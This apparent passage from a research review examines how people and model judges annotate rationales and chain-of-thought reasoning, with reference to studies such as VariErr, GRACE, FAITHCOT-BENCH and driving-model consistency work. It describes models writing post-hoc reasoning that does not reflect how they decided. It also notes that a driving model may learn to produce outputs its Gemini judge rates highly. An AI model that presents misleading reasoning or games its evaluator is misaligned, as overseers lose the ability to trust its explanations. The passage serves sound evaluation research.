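| Reference | Irrelevant words it contains, on average |
|---|---|
| Union of three annotators | 2.6 |
| Union of ten annotators | 7.2 |
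| Words marked by at least three of ten | 0.2 |

The union of the annotators' rationales, which includes every word that anyone marked, gets worse as annotators are added, because each one marks new words by accident. Keeping only the words that at least three of ten annotators marked removes nearly all of these accidental marks. But if 30 percent of people would mark a certain valid word, the same rule would leave that word out 38 percent of the time.

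A soft reference gives accidental marks less weight only when there are enough annotators. If one of three annotators marks a word by accident and one marks another word for a good reason, both words get a share of one third. With a hundred annotators, the accidental word's share would be near 0.05 and the valid word's near 0.30. Most rationale datasets have two or three annotators per text, too few to tell such words apart.

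Researchers can also ask annotators to check their reasons. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built the VariErr dataset to separate errors from legitimate variation. After explaining their labels, the annotators judged whether each explanation, their own or someone else's, made sense for its label. If the annotators who chose a label rejected their own explanations for it, the researchers treated the label as an error. A label that only one annotator chose could therefore remain valid if that annotator still accepted the explanation.

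This procedure should catch slips and careless answers, which annotators are likely to reject when they see them again, but not misunderstandings they still hold. Researchers could adapt it to highlighted words by showing each rationale to several people and asking whether those words alone support the label. They could then score a model against the approved rationale it matches best. A worker who marked only the first word would no longer raise a bad map's score, and both the acting words and the script words would remain acceptable.

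Using a model's errors to find bad annotations is riskier. The SRA paper removed the 335 HateXplain posts with problematic labels, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 0.696 to 0.814. But the researchers had reviewed only the classifier's errors, so removing any of them would raise its accuracy. If a classifier is right on 70 of 100 posts and reviewers discard 17 of its 30 errors, its accuracy rises to 70/83, or 84 percent, whether or not those 17 labels were mistaken. The IoU score, which the researchers did not use to choose posts for review, rose only from 0.539 to 0.561. The paper acknowledges that some of the 335 labels may reflect legitimate disagreement.

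### Whether similarity makes an explanation useful

Some researchers object to similarity scores in general, and a better set of human rationales would not resolve their objection. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, argue that using these scores means assuming that explanations more like human ones are more useful to readers. In a crowdsourcing study of question-answering systems that explain their answers, they found that the scores correlated poorly with people's ratings of the explanations. They also found that the scores became less informative the more often researchers used them, an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it.

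People also disagree when they rate rationales, as the low agreement among UNIREX's raters showed. Muscato and colleagues had five people rate the soft model's rationales for 40 posts, and these raters often disagreed as well. One post was a joke that girls were joining the Boy Scouts to bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The model marked *real* and *women* but not *sandwiches*. On a five-point plausibility scale, the raters gave this rationale scores of 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Measuring whether an explanation helps people do something, such as notice a wrong prediction, would avoid relying on their opinion of it.

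SRA shows how much a similarity score can rise when researchers optimize for it. The classifier's IoU score was 0.019 without the attention penalty and 0.572 with the strongest penalty, while its F1 for classifying posts changed only from 0.671 to 0.694. Faithfulness results were mixed at the penalty weight the paper chose for its main experiments. SRA's attention maps did better than an ordinary BERT classifier's on sufficiency (−0.013 vs. 0.057, where lower is better). They did slightly worse on comprehensiveness (0.417 vs. 0.447, where higher is better), which means that deleting the highlighted words reduced the model's confidence slightly less.

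## Human judgments of a model's written reasoning

People can also judge the evidence that a language model itself cites, or the chain of thought it writes. They disagree about these too, and they cannot answer some of researchers' questions from the text alone.

### Words that models pick as their own evidence

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to classify texts and then list the words that supported their answers. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, whether news articles contained signs of forced labor, and whether sentences from Wikipedia supported or refuted claims about climate change. Brandl and Eberle measured agreement between the models' words and human rationales with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

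| Task | Kappa between models and people |
|---|---|
| Film reviews | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labor: excessive overtime | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labor: physical and sexual violence | 0.27–0.41 |
| Forced labor: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19–0.27 |
| Forced labor: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12–0.17 |
| Climate claims | 0.12–0.24 |

The four forced-labor rows are warning signs defined by the International Labour Organization, not news articles, although the paper calls them "articles". Words such as *hours* and *violence* are obvious evidence of overtime and abuse, while the evidence of vulnerability consists mostly of general words such as *workers* and *women*. The models were also worse at detecting vulnerability.

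Two people both annotated 100 of the news articles, and their rationales had an average IoU of 0.73 across all the warning signs. This average can't show whether people also disagree more about vulnerability than about overtime. Only one person annotated each of the other articles, so most of the reference reflects one annotator's habits.

On the climate claims, the three annotators had an average kappa of only 0.36 with each other. One claim was that the polar bear population has been growing, with no place or period given. A retrieved Wikipedia sentence mentioned bears but not polar bears, and each annotator had to decide whether it counted as evidence.

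The best model's kappa of 0.24 is well below what a perfect model would have, although it is fairly close to the annotators' kappa of 0.36 with each other. By the square-root rule, a perfect model would have a kappa of about 0.60 with one annotator, and more with the three combined. The comparison is rough because Brandl and Eberle calculated the human and model figures differently. They pooled all the words for the human figure, but for the model they averaged over claims and left out sentences that it had classified wrongly.

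All the figures in the table cover only correct classifications. They therefore can't show whether people would recognize the evidence behind a model's mistakes.

Brandl and Eberle also tested faithfulness on the film reviews and news articles by masking words and measuring how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Overall, masking the words a model had picked reduced that preference at least as much as masking the words people had marked. However, Brandl and Eberle masked the words in whichever order had the largest effect, and the effect was weaker when the words were masked in random order. The test shows that the words the models picked included influential ones, but not that every word mattered.

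### Three questions about a chain of thought

A chain of thought makes claims and draws conclusions, so annotators can ask more about it than about a list of words. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, give an example in which a model had a passage stating that the French won the Battle of Borodino. The model quoted a sentence about how the Russian army had withstood the attack, and concluded that the Russians had won. An annotator could ask three questions about this step:

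- Is it correct? The passage contradicts it, so it is not.
- Does the answer follow from it? If the model goes on to answer "the Russians", it does.
- Does it reflect how the model decided? The text can't settle this. The model may have misread the sentence exactly as it wrote, or it may have favored the Russians for another reason and found the quotation afterwards.

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for three different properties. Pham and colleagues call a step faithful if the source supports it. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, call reasoning faithful if the final answer is consistent with it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, ask whether the reasoning reflects the model's internal process. Only this last use matches Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, and Zhao and colleagues say that theirs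 is weaker. The same chain of thought can therefore count as faithful in one study and unfaithful in another without any annotator making a mistake.

### Checking steps against a source

GRACE contains chains of thought from ten models answering questions about Wikipedia passages and questions from logic exams. Pham and colleagues removed more than half of the exam questions because the passage alone did not contain enough information to answer them. For the remaining exam questions, annotators had all the information they needed to check each step.

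In the study by Pham and colleagues, four annotators trained on a list of error types worked in two pairs. Within each pair, both annotators first decided whether a chain of thought was suitable, then independently labeled every step as supported or unsupported and chose an error type for each unsupported one. If they disagreed, a fifth person discussed the conflict with them and made the decision. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for whether a step was supported and 0.75 for the type of error. These figures probably describe the labels before the fifth person settled any conflicts, because the study reports them as agreement between annotators who worked independently.

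This agreement is high, especially since Pham and colleagues chose chains of thought on which three language models had disagreed. The training and the removal of unsuitable cases must have helped. The two pairs labeled different chains of thought, so the kappas don't show whether the pairs would have agreed with each other.

One model had to determine where the film director Mario Bava died. It inferred Rome because his film was Italian and the documents mentioned a Polish embassy there. The two annotators labeled this step unsupported, but a more lenient pair might have accepted some such inferences. Both pairs could have a high kappa while applying different standards.

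A step can be supported even if the model didn't need it. Of the chains of thought with at least one unsupported step, 49.5 percent still ended in the correct answer, sometimes because the model relied on something true it had learned in training and sometimes because it corrected itself in a later step.

### Whether the answer follows from the reasoning

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied models that drive a car from camera images. Before planning a path, the model describes the scene, justifies what it is about to do and names a maneuver, such as "yield". Four people judged whether the parts of each output were consistent with one another, for 100 outputs. Foutter and colleagues then had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro make the same judgments.

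| Parts compared | Kappa between two people | Gemini and one person | Gemini and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.683 |
| Scene and justification | 0.526 | 0.385 | 0.523 |
| Justification and maneuver | 0.685 | 0.720 | 0.832 |
| Maneuver and path | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.734 |
| Justification and path | 0.587 | 0.628 | 0.740 |

The kappas between people are averages over all six pairs of annotators. They are lower than the 0.82 in GRACE, but this doesn't show that consistency is harder to judge than support, because GRACE had different annotators, who judged text instead of images and driving paths. Comparisons within the table are safer, since the same four people judged the same outputs.

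Even these comparisons can mislead, because a single annotator can lower the average. Agreement was much lower on whether a description matches an image (0.475) than on whether a maneuver follows from its justification (0.685), but one annotator accounts for most of the difference. On the scene descriptions, that person's kappas with the others were only 0.26 or 0.27, while the other three averaged 0.69 among themselves, about the same as the agreement on maneuvers. That annotator may have been careless, or may have noticed errors that the other three overlooked.

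The 0.526 is also difficult to interpret because Foutter and colleagues define the comparison in two ways. In the main text, it is whether the justification follows from the written scene description. In the appendix, it is whether the image supports the justification. A justification that mentions a pedestrian could pass the second test and fail the first if the pedestrian is visible in the image but missing from the description.

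Inconsistency between a model's written reasoning and its answer can be good evidence that the reasoning did not determine the answer. Zhao and colleagues asked models questions about images and started the models' reasoning with a false statement about the image. Some models continued to argue for the wrong answer and then gave the right one, so something other than the written argument must have produced it. The models that best resisted the false statements were also the most inconsistent, even when no false statement had been added.

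Consistency is weaker evidence, because a model can choose an answer first and then write reasoning that fits it. Foutter and colleagues make this point formally. They define a model as faithful if each part of its output depends only on the part before it. Such a model would pass every consistency check by a perfect judge, but so could a model that didn't use its own reasoning. The definition is also strict enough to exclude a model that used its reasoning but also used the image again before planning the path.

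### Labels for how a model decided

Shen and colleagues asked people directly whether a model's reasoning reflected how it had decided. They collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, which answered questions on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts on language-model reasoning labeled them in three rounds:

1. Each expert labeled every chain of thought alone, recorded how confident they were, and gave a reason and the responsible steps if they judged it unfaithful.
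2. They discussed cases where they disagreed or were unsure, and tried to persuade each other. They also developed a more detailed list of signs of unfaithfulness from the patterns they had noticed.
3. They checked each other's labels against this list, discussed the remaining disagreements until they agreed, and discarded the cases they could not resolve.

Shen and colleagues report kappas between 0.81 and 0.97 for the four sets of questions as evidence that the labels are reliable, but these kappas measure agreement on the final labels.

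Suppose two experts each judge 300 of 1,000 chains of thought unfaithful, but only 200 chains are judged unfaithful by both. They disagree on 200 cases, and their kappa is 0.52. If they then resolve 150 of these disagreements and discard the other 50 cases, their kappa on the remaining 950 is 1. A high final kappa can therefore follow poor initial agreement. Discarding unresolved cases also makes the benchmark easier, because it removes the cases that people found hardest to agree on.

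The experts could not see how the model had decided, a more basic problem that a high kappa in the first round would not have solved. Their instructions told them to read the question, the chain of thought and the final answer. Suppose one model works through five steps to reach an answer, while another recalls the answer immediately and then writes the same five steps. Because the texts are identical, annotators have to give both the same label, so they could agree perfectly on thousands of such pairs and still be wrong about one model in each.

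Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal process directly, so they look for visible signs instead, on the theory that unfaithful reasoning tends to leave traces in the text. The most common sign, at 24 percent, was skipping an essential step. A missing step makes an explanation incomplete, but the model may have worked it out without writing it down, and the steps it did write may still have led to the answer.

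In one example, the question was what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep", concluded that it had never stood for anything, and chose the correct answer. The experts labeled the reasoning unfaithful because it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, although its steps seem to follow from one another. For another chain of thought, the reason recorded for the label was "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". Other readers might well disagree with either judgment, and nothing in the text could prove them wrong.

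The labels may also partly reflect how good the reasoning is. Under the instructions, reasoning could be faithful even if it contained errors, but gaps and contradictions counted as signs of unfaithfulness. The experts labeled 204 of 393 chains of thought with wrong answers unfaithful (52 percent), compared with 185 of 790 with correct answers (23 percent). This difference could arise because models' explanations are less faithful when their answers are wrong, or because the experts mistook poor arguments for unfaithful ones.

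### Model judges checked against human labels

People can't read every chain of thought, so researchers often use a language model as the judge and check a sample of its verdicts against human labels. This check shows whether the judge can replace the annotators, but any limits of their labels carry over to the judge.

Shen and colleagues tested eleven methods of detecting unfaithful reasoning against their experts' labels. The table shows F1 scores for four of these methods, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and question set.

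| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.32 |
| Insert a mistake into the reasoning and see whether the answer changes | 0.45 |
| Language model judges each step | 0.55 |
| Language model judges the whole chain of thought | 0.62 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that language-model judges work best. But their prompt for judging faithfulness uses the same definitions and three labels as the annotators' instructions, and the judge reads the same text as the annotators. If the annotators' labels reflect how convincing the reasoning looks, a judge that reads the text has an advantage over a test that changes the reasoning and measures the effect on the answer.

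In the test with inserted mistakes, a model may notice the mistake and correct it, or the mistake may be in a step that doesn't matter. The test's low score could come from these problems or from errors in the labels, and the benchmark provides no way to tell which.

Foutter and colleagues checked Gemini against their four annotators before using it to label 40,000 outputs. On four of the five comparisons, Gemini agreed with individual annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. On the fifth, between scene and justification, Gemini's average kappa with an individual annotator was 0.385, compared with 0.526 between annotators. Foutter and colleagues still accepted its labels, partly because its kappa with the majority was 0.523, almost the same as between annotators.

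Those two figures are not comparable, because a majority contains fewer errors than one person's labels. Foutter and colleagues also left out the nine outputs on which the annotators split two against two. For a rough estimate of what a fifth person would have scored, suppose consistent and inconsistent outputs are equally common and each annotator is independently right 86 percent of the time. Any two annotators would then have a kappa of 0.52, and the four would split evenly on about 9 percent of outputs, close to the real figures. An equally accurate fifth annotator would have a kappa of about 0.70 with the majority, well above Gemini's 0.523.

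Gemini's errors could have affected every later stage of the project. Foutter and colleagues trained a smaller model on Gemini's labels and used that model's judgments to reward a driving model for consistent reasoning. They then used Gemini to evaluate the results. On German roads, Gemini rated 61.4 percent of the driving model's outputs fully consistent, compared with 57.5 percent for the best alternative. The improvement may be partly real and partly a result of the driving model learning to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly.

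Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to judge responses to 66 images to which they had added hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists. The driving model's reasoning and path were both fully appropriate in only five scenes, compared with three for each of the alternatives, a difference too small to show much. Having people label a sample of the model's outputs after training would be a better test of whether its reasoning had improved.

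Agreement between several model judges doesn't replace this kind of check. Zhao and colleagues had three language models judge whether answers were consistent with the reasoning before them, and Fleiss' kappa for the three ranged from 0.81 to 0.88, so the result is unlikely to depend much on which of the three they used. But agreement among model judges, like agreement among human annotators, can't reveal mistakes that all of them share.

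GRACE is a better basis for testing judges, because its annotators could check each step against the source. The best model Pham and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 of 0.81 for detecting unsupported steps. With about 40 percent of steps unsupported, the annotators' kappa of 0.82 corresponds to an F1 of about 0.89, so the annotators agreed with each other more than the model agreed with the final labels. The model would probably do better on ordinary chains of thought, because Pham and colleagues chose ones on which other language models had disagreed.

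Instructions affect a model judge's results, as they do a human annotator's. The open model Gemma 4 had an F1 of 0.78 when Pham and colleagues gave it their list of error types, and 0.69 when they asked it only whether each step was supported.

Two judges can also rate different shares of steps as supported in the same reasoning. Pham and colleagues trained models of three sizes, with and without a reward for supported steps, and used a Qwen model and a Gemma model to judge their reasoning. For the medium-sized model before training, Qwen rated 77.3 percent of steps as supported and Gemma rated 74.3 percent. This three-point gap is larger than the effect of the reward at that size, which was 1.0 point by Qwen's ratings and 0.6 by Gemma's.

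Within each size, both judges ranked the versions in the same order. A comparison between two models can therefore be sound if the same judge evaluates both, but rates from studies that used different judges can't be compared. The agreement on rankings is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pham and colleagues had trained the reward model on labels from judges in the same two families.
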